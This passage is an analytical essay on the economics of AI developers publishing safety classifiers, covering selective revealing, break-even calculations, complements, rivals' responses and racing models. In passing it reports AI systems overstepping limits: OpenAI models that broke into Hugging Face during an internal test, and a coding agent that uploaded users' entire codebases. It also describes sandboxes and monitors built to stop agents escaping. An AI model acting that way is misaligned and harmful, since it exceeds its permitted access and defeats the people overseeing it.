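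Splitting a product this way can also serve a commercial purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI published the command-line program for Codex Security, a tool that finds flaws in code, but restricted access to the scanner. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, called this a "land grab" in the market for application security. Codex Security checks software rather than guarding a model, but a developer could split a safety classifier in the same way for the same reason.

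A developer can also replace a classifier in its own products and then publish the old one. Outside users get a weaker tool, and the developer can't release it until the replacement is finished. The delay may also give less protection than planned. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Mistral's Shieldstral suggests that others can match safeguards, as well as language models, within months.

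Sharing only with vetted parties keeps the safeguard away from most attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington did this with the largest version of Grover, a model they had built to generate fake news so that others could study the threat. Anyone who wanted that version had to email them, until they released it openly several months later. A developer that vets applicants has to pay for the checks and loses much of the goodwill and outside testing that a public release would bring. Leaks also become more likely as the group grows. Swire pointed out that if Microsoft tried to tell only authorised representatives about a flaw in its Outlook email program, thousands or even millions of people might need to know. Five large AI developers could keep a secret much better than five thousand forums, but they are also one another's closest competitors, so sharing with them may do the most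 harm to a developer's commercial lead.

Finally, a developer can publish one safeguard and run others behind it, though the extra layers take work to build, use more computing and slow down answers. How much protection they add depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous messages and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they share the same weaknesses, up to 10% do. Two filters trained from the same base model on the same examples may provide little more protection than one.

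Account monitoring is a good layer to keep private. Swire compared surveillance to a hidden camera, which, unlike the pit, can record one trespasser after another without being discovered. But acting on the footage can reveal the camera. During the First World War, British intelligence decoded a German offer of alliance to Mexico, then made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that Germany would keep using the code. A developer that closes an account as soon as its monitoring flags an attack may show the attacker what triggered the flag, but waiting to hide the method gives the attacker more time to do harm.

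## What the releasing firm gains, and when a release pays

The fourth premise of the argument for secrecy is that a firm loses more to rivals by publishing a safeguard than it gains. The firm may gain free repairs, cheaper upkeep, influence over standards, trust, easier recruitment and more demand for its other products. AI developers have published almost no figures on these gains, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

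### Revealing part of a technology

Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, explain why some firms give away innovations that they could have kept secret or patented. One reason is that secrets don't last. They cite Edwin Mansfield's 1985 study of 100 American firms, which found that details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. A firm that publishes therefore gives up only months of exclusive use. Selling licences is seldom a good alternative, since it usually brings in little income outside chemicals and pharmaceuticals.

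Firms also tend to publish only part of what they have. Joachim Henkel calls this selective revealing, in which a firm weighs the commercial effects before choosing which parts of a technology to publish. His *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006) draws on 268 survey responses about embedded Linux, versions of the free Linux operating system that run inside devices. On average, firms revealed about half of the code they had developed, and they received informal development help from other firms.

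That survey is weaker evidence of free choice than it looks. As Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy point out in *The emergence of openness* (2014), the Linux licence obliged most of those firms to disclose their code eventually, so they could choose only when. The 2014 study examines a voluntary choice by makers of computer components such as processors and single-board computers. Each component needs a driver, a program that lets the operating system use it, and the makers could keep their Linux drivers secret. Publishing a driver reveals the design of part of the product.

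Of the 67 firms with usable answers for 2006, 24 published all their drivers, 22 published some and 21 published none. Firms already in the Linux market in 2000 had raised the average share they published from 52% to 61%. Firms started publishing mainly because customers asked. One manufacturer said that if it stopped providing the code, customers would be "on the phone in five minutes". Buyers wanted to fix faults themselves, adapt the code and depend less on the supplier.

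In the same survey, 80% of respondents agreed that available source code was a valuable marketing argument. These were managers' opinions, and the survey did not measure whether openness raised their firms' profits. Most AI buyers also do not seem to be asking for published safeguards, such as classifiers, the way component buyers asked for drivers.

Henkel and colleagues also say that a firm is right to keep its driver closed if the component is ordinary and the driver is what makes the product better than a competitor's. One European manufacturer shipped such drivers in a form customers could run but not read, and showed the source code only to those who signed a confidentiality agreement. Openness was most attractive to firms whose technology was not the best on the market, because they had less to lose. Intel, for instance, tried to compete in graphics with ATI and NVIDIA by offering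 driver source code instead of superior hardware.

### A model of the choice

Harhoff and colleagues model the trade-off mathematically, using two competing firms that could both use an innovation one of them has developed. If that firm keeps the innovation secret, it earns an extra profit of *δ*. If it reveals the innovation, an outside manufacturer can improve it and sell the better version to both firms.

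The result depends on four other quantities. The improvement makes the innovation worth (1 + *μ*) times as much. The rival finds it only a fraction *γ* as useful, because the innovator designed it for its own circumstances. A share *α* of the rival's gain comes out of the innovator's profit, and adopting the improved version costs *c*. The innovator should reveal when

(1 + μ)δ − αγ(1 + μ)δ − c > δ

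provided that the rival would find the improved version worth its cost. Otherwise the manufacturer will not make it.

Suppose a gaming platform has a chat filter worth $1 million to it. If the platform released the filter, outside developers would double its value to $2 million, and adopting the improved version would cost the platform $250,000. A rival would find the improved filter 60% as useful, a gain of $1.2 million. If half of that gain comes at the platform's expense, the platform ends up with $2 million − $600,000 − $250,000, or $1.15 million, so it profits from the release. If the whole gain comes at the platform's expense, it ends up with only $550,000 and would do better to keep the filter private.

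In this model, revealing an innovation is never profitable if nobody improves it (*μ* = 0). But by design, the model leaves out reputation and any increase in the value of the firm's other assets, either of which could still make a release profitable.

The model also fits some firms better than others, because it describes companies that use an innovation themselves, such as a platform that filters its own chat. A developer that sells access to an AI model with built-in safeguards has more to lose by publishing them, because its customers may be paying partly for those safeguards.

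### Outside fixes and shared upkeep

Roblox and Discord have both given tools to ROOST, the nonprofit for open safety tools. Discord gave Osprey, the rules engine that records why a system made a moderation decision. Roblox earns its money from games and Discord from a chat service, and neither depends on selling moderation software. Few Discord users will leave because a smaller platform uses Osprey to get better at removing abuse, so *α* is low in the model's terms.

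Libraries were in a similar position when they began to use computerised catalogues. In an Australian study that Harhoff and colleagues cite, 26% of libraries had modified the code of their catalogue system. They shared their changes freely with other libraries and with suppliers, and the suppliers adopted the changes that enough users wanted. Since each library served different patrons, it lost nothing by helping another.

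A company can encourage this kind of help. Technicon sold the first automated machines for analysing blood chemistry, and laboratory staff developed new tests and parts for them. Technicon sponsored publications and seminars where the staff described their work, and it adopted more than 20 of their innovations without paying for them. The staff got a better machine and credit from their peers.

ROOST is trying something similar for safety models. When it launched gpt-oss-safeguard with OpenAI, it set up a community on the code-sharing site GitHub, where practitioners can compare results, and announced a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face. This effort matters because publishing files does not by itself attract help. Among the component makers that Henkel and colleagues studied, whether a firm got technical help depended on whether it simply put code on its website or joined existing projects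 and worked with outside developers.

Besides one-off repairs, the releasing firm gets help with upkeep. Software has to change whenever the systems around it change, and once a firm's code is part of the official version of Linux, other people keep it up to date. An American component maker said that developing drivers with the Linux community "cuts down on our costs".

A safety developer would probably save more this way by releasing code than by releasing classifier weights. If an outsider corrects a line in Osprey, its maintainers can check the change and add it. If an outsider retrains gpt-oss-safeguard to recognise a new kind of scam, the result is a separate model. To add the correction to its own version, OpenAI would need the training examples, which the outsider may keep private, and another round of testing.

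Competing firms can still share the upkeep of a tool if none of them controls the project. NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with partners across the technology industry in July 2026 to promote open tools for securing AI systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), Microsoft contributed a system that uses several AI models to find exploitable bugs, and HPE contributed a framework for verifying the identity of software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes the foundation's role as providing a neutral home where competitors can work on infrastructure they all need.

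The savings are plausible, but no public figures show how much work outsiders have saved OpenAI, Discord, Roblox or the alliance's members.

### Influence over standards

A published design can become the standard. Harhoff and colleagues argue that this may discourage others from developing alternatives, and that a firm gains a lasting advantage if the design suits its own circumstances better than anyone else's. The first firm to publish has the best chance of setting the standard, so competitors may race to publish their designs.

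IBM gained from releasing information about a new chip-making process in the 1990s. It was the first company to develop a way to wire computer chips with copper instead of aluminium, which greatly improved their performance. To use the process at scale, it needed new machines from equipment suppliers, but these were so expensive to design that suppliers would build only what they could sell to the whole industry. IBM therefore released enough information to make its approach the standard and kept sensitive details private. It began sharing only after it had established a lead, because another firm might otherwise have used the knowledge to reach the market first.

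Openness has been found to suit firms behind the leading edge, but IBM could share while ahead because its suppliers had something it needed and it held back enough to keep its lead. A weaker component maker could publish its driver because the driver gave it little advantage. A leading AI developer that publishes a classifier does not usually depend on outside suppliers as IBM did.

Standards have had a more direct use in detecting child abuse images. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid and donated it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The tool turns an image into a digital fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or slightly edits it. Companies can compare fingerprints without sharing the illegal images, but only if they all calculate the fingerprints in the same way. Each organisation that adopts the method therefore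 makes a shared list of fingerprints more useful to the others.

Microsoft licensed PhotoDNA free of charge to qualified organisations but did not publish the algorithm. Facebook, now Meta, went further in August 2019 and released the code for PDQ, its method of fingerprinting images, for anyone to use. Both companies earned their money from software and advertising, so they gave up little by sharing. Any commercial benefit is hard to identify, as there is no public estimate of extra sales from either tool. Both companies also had strong legal and moral reasons to help remove the images.

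Language-model safeguards give their publisher less control over a standard. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University whom Nolan quotes, warned that industry-wide adoption of OpenAI's standards could institutionalise one view of safety. But a platform that uses gpt-oss-safeguard adopts only OpenAI's method and writes its own rules. OpenAI's six policies for teenage users could spread its judgements more directly, but they are plain text that a competitor's model can also use, so wide adoption would not tie anyone to OpenAI's products.

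### Trust and recruitment

In 1959 Volvo introduced a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and it let other carmakers use the patent for free. Volvo's name later became closely associated with safety. People often cite this story to argue for giving safety technology away, but it doesn't show how much the free patent contributed to Volvo's reputation, because Volvo also did decades of other safety work and we can't know what would have happened if it had enforced the patent. Patents are also public, so Volvo gave up royalties and the power to exclude rivals but no secret, whereas an AI developer that publishes classifier weights does give up a secret.

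Publication can create trust by letting outsiders check a claim. It is also hard to reverse, and Henkel and colleagues note that this makes it a more credible commitment than a promise.

SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, tried to regain trust through openness in July 2026. The episode involved Grok Build, a coding agent that writes and edits software for a user. Because Grok Build is not safety infrastructure, the episode is useful only as a test of openness as a response to lost trust.

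A security researcher recorded Grok Build's network traffic and found that the program was copying users' entire codebases, including past versions, to cloud storage, according to Huxiu's *马斯克连夜开源Grok Build，但84万行代码里还留着上传用户整个代码库的痕迹* (2026). In a test on 12 gigabytes of code, the model needed about 192 kilobytes, but the program uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, roughly 27,800 times as much. Turning off the setting that let the company use data to improve its models did not stop the uploads. The researcher did not find that two competing products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, copied entire codebases this way.

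Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, promised to delete the data and publish Grok Build's code to increase trust in the product. The company released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence within days. In less than 20 hours, 12,100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) the project. According to *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash* (Mullick, 2026), Musk also promised to publish all the code of his social network X, but gave no timetable.

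The published code let outsiders check part of the repair. The upload function was still there, but the company had disabled it with a setting on its own servers. In principle, it could turn the function back on without sending users a new version. Outsiders also could not confirm that the company had deleted the data it had collected. A safety developer has the same difficulty if it publishes a classifier and says its chatbot uses it, because customers can examine the classifier but not the servers.

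Stars measure attention, but not how many users came back or whether any paid more, and neither account of the release gives sales figures. The evidence that OpenAI gained goodwill is just as weak, because it is one expert's impression a week after the release. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that the community seemed to receive gpt-oss-safeguard well and saw OpenAI as giving something back.

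Releasing safety tools may also help a developer recruit. Harhoff and colleagues cite research suggesting that programmers publish good code partly to build a reputation with their peers and improve their job prospects. An employer that allows this could attract people who want others to see their work, but publishing could also make those people easier for competitors to find and hire.

Managers sometimes fear that such employees will publish too much. *Champions of Revealing*, a study of company programmers who also worked on open-source projects, looked for signs that a belief in free software led them to disclose commercially harmful information, and found none. It concluded that managers sometimes seemed too worried about openness. But no public evidence shows that releasing a safeguard helped an AI developer hire or keep anyone.

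### Making a complement cheap

The clearest way to profit from a free release is to sell something that people use with it. A complement is a product that people usually buy together with another, such as petrol for a car. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people travel there and hotels can charge more. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, wrote in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." They try to make the complements so interchangeable and cheap that more people can afford the companies' own products. *Laws of Tech* suggests that Spolsky probably drew on *Information Rules*, by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian (1999).

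Spolsky used the strategy to explain why large companies paid programmers to write free software. Netscape gave away its web browser because it sold server software, and more people browsing meant more demand for servers. IBM supported open-source business software because it was becoming a consulting company, and customers who spent less on software could spend more on consulting.

The strategy can also fail, which helps explain why IBM kept so little of the profit from its PC. IBM documented the connections inside the machine so that other companies would make cheap memory cards and similar parts. They did, and demand for the PC rose. But the same documents helped competitors build compatible computers, and Microsoft had kept the right to sell its operating system to all of them. Spolsky finds Sun Microsystems' choice stranger. Sun sold computers but promoted Java, which let the same program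 run on anyone's hardware and so made Sun's computers easier to replace.

A free safeguard could make it easier for customers to switch AI developers. Suppose a bank uses a leading developer's model and its built-in filters. To change supplier, the bank would have to test and adjust a new set of filters. If it instead ran a published classifier that works with any model, it could change models and keep much of its safety system. This would help a developer trying to win the bank's business and hurt its current supplier.

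NVIDIA is in a safer position because it sells chips to customers regardless of which model they prefer. In September 2026 it launched the Open Agent Safety Platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to NVIDIA (2026), a free program called OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, and a second layer, Sentry, monitors the agent from separate hardware. Sentry is meant to stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its sandbox.

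NVIDIA gives away the software layer, OpenShell, and sells the hardware that the other layer, Sentry, runs on. Gibson (2026), in *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar*, reports that others can extend OpenShell to work on Arm and Intel processors, although NVIDIA advertises how little it slows down work on its own Vera processor. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, an NVIDIA chip that handles a server's data traffic. In NVIDIA's largest systems, that chip sits on the agent's only path to the model, so an agent that broke out of the software sandbox would still have to get past it. A customer who wants both layers as NVIDIA designed them therefore has to buy NVIDIA hardware.

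NVIDIA could also gain from safety software that runs on competitors' chips if the software makes businesses more willing to use agents. The company compares its platform with the encrypted connections and browser sandboxes that made people comfortable shopping online. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, adds that NVIDIA's code runs beneath so many AI systems that a flaw in it can become a risk for the whole industry. Better security protects customers and the demand for chips.

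"Free AI should be great for chips," NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). On an earlier earnings call, CIO Dive reported, he said that open models had encouraged businesses to adopt AI. Bill Wong, an analyst quoted in The Daily Upside's *Nvidia makes its latest show of support for open source AI*, argued that free software leaves a business with more money for hardware.

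All three statements are about models, and Huang has an interest in people believing him. Investors briefly took the opposite view in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap and powerful model. They sold NVIDIA's shares, partly because more efficient models might need less hardware. A safety monitor is less likely to reduce demand for chips because running it takes extra computation. Still, NVIDIA's accounts of the platform do not include figures for how many chips it has sold or is likely to sell.

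The alliance may also benefit NVIDIA politically. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to treat open models and security tools as defensive assets, and cites the refusals Hugging Face met during its July break-in to support this. The post lists more than 100 partners, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* says that how a company makes money helps predict its position, with hardware sellers more enthusiastic about open weights than developers of closed models. Google and OpenAI are exceptions, since both signed a related industry letter supporting open weights.

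### OpenAI as a challenger

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard may also have had a competitive purpose. Nolan reported that some people wondered whether OpenAI wanted to weaken Anthropic's advantage with businesses, its reputation for stronger guardrails. Anthropic used its own classifiers to enforce written rules, and OpenAI's release gave developers a similar capability for free. If every business could have adjustable guardrails, fewer would need to choose Claude to get them.

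The commentators inferred this motive. OpenAI referred the reporter to its launch post and technical report, where it presents the release as a way to share safety tools. The theory is plausible because OpenAI was behind Anthropic in business use at the time, and a challenger has more reason than a leader to make the leader's distinctive feature common. But OpenAI may have had several motives, and the release would also make sense if it mainly wanted outside testing or goodwill.

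If OpenAI did hope to weaken Anthropic, market shares do not show that it succeeded. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model access rose over roughly the year after the release. Coding ability and price probably influenced that share far more than any classifier did, so OpenAI might have lost more business without the release. Nobody has published a comparison that could separate the release's effect from the effects of coding ability and price.

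The plan would also have had a practical weakness. Claude comes with safeguards that already work with it, whereas a business that downloads OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has to run the model and write its own policies. The business can also use this classifier to filter Claude's answers. OpenAI might then have improved its competitor's product without gaining from it, unless customers also bought more from OpenAI.

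### A break-even calculation

A firm can compare all this by adding up its gains and costs over the same period. Releasing the safeguard pays if

K + D > (M/12) × r × T + W + C

On the left, *K* is the upkeep cost that outsiders save the firm, and *D* is the added profit on complements. On the right, *M* is the yearly profit the firm earns because of its safeguards, *r* is the share of that profit that depends on the released part, and *T* is the lead time lost, in months. *W* is the added loss from attackers who learn from the release, and *C* is the cost of preparing and supporting it. The term with *M* is the loss to rivals from the earlier formula, with time counted in months instead of years.

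The following numbers are invented, because no developer has published its own. Suppose that outsiders save the firm $2 million in upkeep and the release adds $5 million in profit on complements, for a total gain of $7 million. Safeguards earn the firm $10 million a month, a tenth of which depends on the released classifier, and the release shortens the firm's lead by six months. The firm then loses $6 million to rivals ($10 million × 0.1 × 6). Breaches cost another $0.5 million and the release itself costs $1 million, for a total of $7.5 million. The costs exceed the gain, so the firm should keep the classifier private.

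It would break even if it lost 5.5 months of lead instead of six. Small changes like this can reverse the answer, as can a different kind of firm:

| Invented case | *M*, $ million a year | *T*, months | Gains, $ million | Costs, $ million | Does release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 120 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | No |
| Leader, with free substitutes available | 120 | 3 | 7 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Challenger | 24 | 6 | 7 | 2.7 | Yes |
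| Chip seller with no safeguard profit | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1.5 | Yes |

Good free substitutes strengthen the leader's case for release because rivals would soon have caught up anyway. But they probably also reduce the gains from release, since another free classifier adds less to a market that already has several. In the second row, the release would stop paying only if the added profit on complements fell from $5 million to about $2.5 million.

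The challenger has less to lose because its safeguards earn it less. It can also publish something close to its best work, as the weaker component makers did with their drivers. A chip seller loses no safety business to rivals, so even with no savings on upkeep, it needs only a little more than $1.5 million in extra chip profit to gain from a release. NVIDIA's openness is therefore good business, but it is a poor guide for a developer that sells safe access to its own model.

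For such a developer, the most important decision is what to release. If the leader in the first row published its best classifier, and half of its safeguard profit depended on it, the loss to rivals would rise from $6 million to $30 million. If it published an older or more general version on which only one twentieth of that profit depended, the loss would fall to $3 million and the release would pay. Trust, recruitment and influence over standards could decide a close case, but the firm would have to estimate their value itself.

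## How one firm's release changes its rivals' behaviour

The break-even formula includes the profit a firm loses when rivals catch up, but leaves out what the rivals do next. They may install the safeguard and save money, cut their own safety research, publish something in return, or try to win customers with another feature. These choices affect a rival's risk of a serious accident, which can be expensive for other AI companies.

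### What rivals do with a free safeguard

A rival is most likely to adopt a free tool if the licence allows it and the rival has nothing better. Small developers often have nothing better, but the leading ones have their own classifiers. Download counts and cloud listings don't show whether any leading developer uses a rival's classifier in its own chatbot.

A rival that saves money by using another firm's published safety tools may not spend the savings on safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have too little reason to prevent harms that fall on outsiders, and a firm that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. A rival that saves $3 million on filters might therefore spend it on releasing its next model sooner.

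Rivals are tempted to cut their own research when a free tool does the same job. Suppose five developers each spend $10 million a year on filters for the same harms. One publishes its filter, and the other four each cut their spending by $4 million. Total spending falls by $16 million, but safety suffers little if that money paid for duplicate work.

Cuts to exploratory research would do more damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that firms probably already do too little of it, because they pay the costs upfront and much of the benefit goes to others. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) cites an economic model in which a donor gives innovations away and, under some assumptions, discourages so much private research that growth slows. A firm that cuts too far would also lose the expertise it needs to use the next release. Outsiders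 would struggle to detect such cuts, since a company can stop improving a filter without announcing it.

Once a good free classifier exists, a rival gives up little by releasing a similar one, because keeping it private would earn little. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, and in 2026 IBM, NVIDIA and Mistral released classifiers that accept custom rules. Mistral compared its classifier, Shieldstral, with OpenAI's. The timing is consistent with a response to OpenAI, but Meta had been releasing classifiers since 2023 and Google since 2024, so some of the 2026 releases might have happened anyway.

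Shieldstral also shows how a rival can compete on other features. It handles images, which gpt-oss-safeguard does not, is much smaller, and answers without writing out its reasoning. Rivals are most likely to compete this way when customers can no longer tell the basic products apart. In the wider market for AI models, Anthropic promotes a lower cost per task alongside safety in its prospectus, but it had good reason to cut costs whether or not OpenAI gave away a classifier.

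### Who loses

A free classifier limits what anyone can charge for a similar one. If a bank would spend $80,000 a year running and maintaining the free tool, it should pay at most about $80,000 a year extra for a model with equally good filters built in. A supplier that used to charge $200,000 a year for those filters would have to lower its price or offer something the free tool lacks.

Anthropic's share of business spending rose in the year after OpenAI released its classifier, although Anthropic had seemed the large developer most likely to lose business from the release. Its reputation for strong guardrails had helped it sell Claude to businesses, but a bank that downloads the classifier gets neither that reputation nor a supplier that takes responsibility for the whole system.

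Vendors of paid guardrails have more to lose from a rival's release if the classifier is most of what they sell. Nolan describes training a custom classifier as slow and potentially expensive, so a vendor could charge for doing it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the customer only has to write a policy. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute thought the tool would probably help small enterprises that could not train such a model themselves, and these are natural customers for a guardrail vendor.

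A vendor can also build the free model into a closed product, because gpt-oss-safeguard has an Apache licence, and charge for writing policies, handling alerts or running the system. It loses one source of income but avoids the cost of training a classifier. Amazon's 80% price cut for its content filters shows how quickly prices in this market can fall, but it came ten months before OpenAI's release, so gpt-oss-safeguard did not cause it.

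### When one firm's accident costs the others

Customers who cannot judge the safety of AI models may lose trust in all of them after one company's accident. Governments may also respond with rules that apply to every developer, including those that took more care. A firm can therefore gain from making its competitors safer, even if it cares only about its own profit.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, treat this as a collective action problem. Each company would prefer that everyone develop AI carefully, but each may be tempted to cut corners to get ahead. In their two-company model, a firm should cooperate, meaning invest properly in safety, when

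p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here *p* is the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. The firm earns *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cuts corners alone, and *d* if both cut corners.

Suppose a firm that cooperates on safety gains $10 million if its rival also cooperates and $2 million if the rival cuts corners. If the firm cuts corners instead, it gains $12 million if the rival cooperates and $4 million if both cut corners. If the firm thinks its rival is equally likely to do either, it expects $6 million from cooperating and $8 million from cutting corners, so it cuts corners. Now suppose the risk of a shared disaster turns the $4 million gain into a $1 million loss. The firm now expects only $5.5 million from cutting corners, so it does better by cooperating. Askell and colleagues call this shared risk "shared downside". They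 also recommend joint safety research, partly because solving a safety problem together leaves each company with less to gain by cutting corners.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines how the fear of a shared disaster affects the speed of AI research. In its model, the level of AI that developers can safely build rises at a fixed rate. In one pattern, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond that level, then pauses until the safe level or its rival catches up. A firm can pause because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. Because the rate of safety progress is fixed, the model does not cover a firm that speeds up everyone's safety work by publishing its own.

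The American nuclear industry is an example of competitors helping one another with safety. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the country's most serious nuclear power accident. In the presentation *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, counts 100 new plants cancelled afterwards and no new licence for 32 years. High construction costs also discouraged new plants, but the loss of public trust hurt companies that had nothing to do with Three Mile Island.

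The nuclear industry reacted quickly to the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Leaders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, that by April and May many in the industry saw the need for a way "to help each other focus on safety". INPO was created nine months after the accident, according to testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. It has since inspected plants, trained staff, analysed problems and helped operators fix them.

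Plant owners also had a direct financial reason to check on one another. In the blog post *Why is INPO far more effective than...*, Devanney points out that the US law on nuclear accident liability in effect made the plants one another's insurers, so an owner could lose money because of a mistake at a plant it did not run. Devanney adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but insuring a plant outside it would be nearly impossible.

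AI developers have a weaker version of this arrangement. According to Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* offers recommendations to the Forum and similar groups, with four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. The nuclear case suggests that sharing tools is not enough without inspection and some penalty for ignoring the results. Askell and colleagues contrast INPO with Responsible Care, a less successful programme in the American chemical industry, and suggest that INPO did better because the NRC could monitor it and impose real sanctions.

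Even INPO's position is not secure. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. New companies were founded after the Three Mile Island accident and may see membership mainly as a cost.

In the nuclear industry, an accident at one company hurt the others, but this has not yet clearly happened in AI. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gained ground with businesses, so there is little sign that customers lost trust in the whole industry. When the US government acted on weaknesses in Fable 5's restrictions in June, it blocked Anthropic's models. Neither incident caused harm on the scale that the nuclear industry feared, and a much worse one could have wider effects.

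### How a shared cost changes the decision to publish

The possible gain is easy to add to the break-even calculation. Suppose an accident at a rival would cost the releasing firm $500 million through lost sales and new rules. If the release cuts the yearly chance of that accident from 4% to 3%, the firm gains, in expectation,

(0.04 − 0.03) × $500 million = $5 million a year

This would reverse the market leader's decision in the earlier break-even example. That firm stood to gain $7 million and lose $7.5 million by releasing its classifier, so it did better to keep it private. With the extra $5 million, it would gain $12 million and should publish. Over one year, it would need to lower the rival's risk only from 4% to just under 3.9% to come out ahead.

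These figures are invented, and the 1% reduction is the hardest to justify. It depends on the rival using the classifier and on the classifier preventing the kind of accident that would hurt everyone. A filter on customers' messages would probably not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. The reduction would also be smaller if the rival could already download something nearly as good.

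Other developers would share the benefit without paying for it. If three of them face the same $500 million loss, each also gains $5 million a year from the release. They may therefore all wait for someone else to publish. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes one solution, an insurer owned by the AI companies, which could fund safety research for all of them.

### Openness and the race between developers

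Bostrom considered how openness would affect the world, leaving aside its commercial benefits to the firm. He concluded that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. He was thinking mainly of methods for controlling very advanced AI, but less important tools, such as a forum's spam filter, raise the same question about sharing.

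One reason for his view is that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability. It is obvious when a model can't write working code, but a dangerous weakness may stay hidden for months. Outside researchers are less likely to share the developer's blind spots, and they may care more about the public benefit of safety work than about the product's commercial success.

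The condition about spillover matters because Bostrom was much less confident about publishing code and scientific findings. If everyone has the same algorithms, more companies can stay close to the lead. His example is a developer that needs six months to build and test safety controls for a finished system. With a large lead, it can take the time, but in a close race, doing so would let a less careful competitor pass it. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

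It can be hard to publish safety work without also helping rivals build more capable models. Researchers published reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety work, and it then helped several companies build better chatbots. A classifier with fixed categories of harm is much less likely to help a rival in this way.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies openness and racing in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three competing laboratories during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

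A laboratory that moves faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Each one tries to maximise

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (pΠ + B)

The first term is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where *H* is the total hazard from all the laboratories. The second term reduces the value of money that arrives later, where *T* is the number of months until the laboratory finishes and *r* is the monthly discount rate (not the share of profit called *r* earlier). In the last term, *p* is the chance of winning the prize *Π*, and *B* is the value of the business without the prize.

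A racing laboratory will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* measures how much finishing early improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, so the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the laboratories had to follow a common rule on speed, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. Racing laboratories require a larger reduction because each considers only a third of the hazard it adds, and because it might lose the prize by delaying.

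Gan's Proposition 3 says that open source would remove both of these reasons to race. If every laboratory published every capability finding at once, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each would also bear the full hazard of its own research, since that research would advance everyone's models. They would then slow to the speed of the common rule:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
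|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or complete open source | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% risk is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose *κ* so that racing laboratories would devote 50% of their computing power to capability. With an assumed risk of 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also ignores income from customers during the race, which could change how fast laboratories want to go.

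Gan and Bostrom's apparent disagreement about whether openness slows a race comes from assuming different amounts of openness. In Bostrom's case, companies share much of their knowledge and can still win by adding a final insight or more computing power. In Gan's, nobody can keep any advantage. Gan accepts that real releases fall short of this, since they come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. A delayed release gives the publisher a head start, which brings back part of the race. Real openness is therefore closer to the case that worried Bostrom.

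Proposition 3 covers only capability findings, so it does not support the release of a safety classifier. Gan says that publishing safety findings would have a different effect but does not model it directly. If laboratories shared all their safeguards and kept their capability research private, each could still get ahead and win the prize.

### Cheaper safety can lead to more risk

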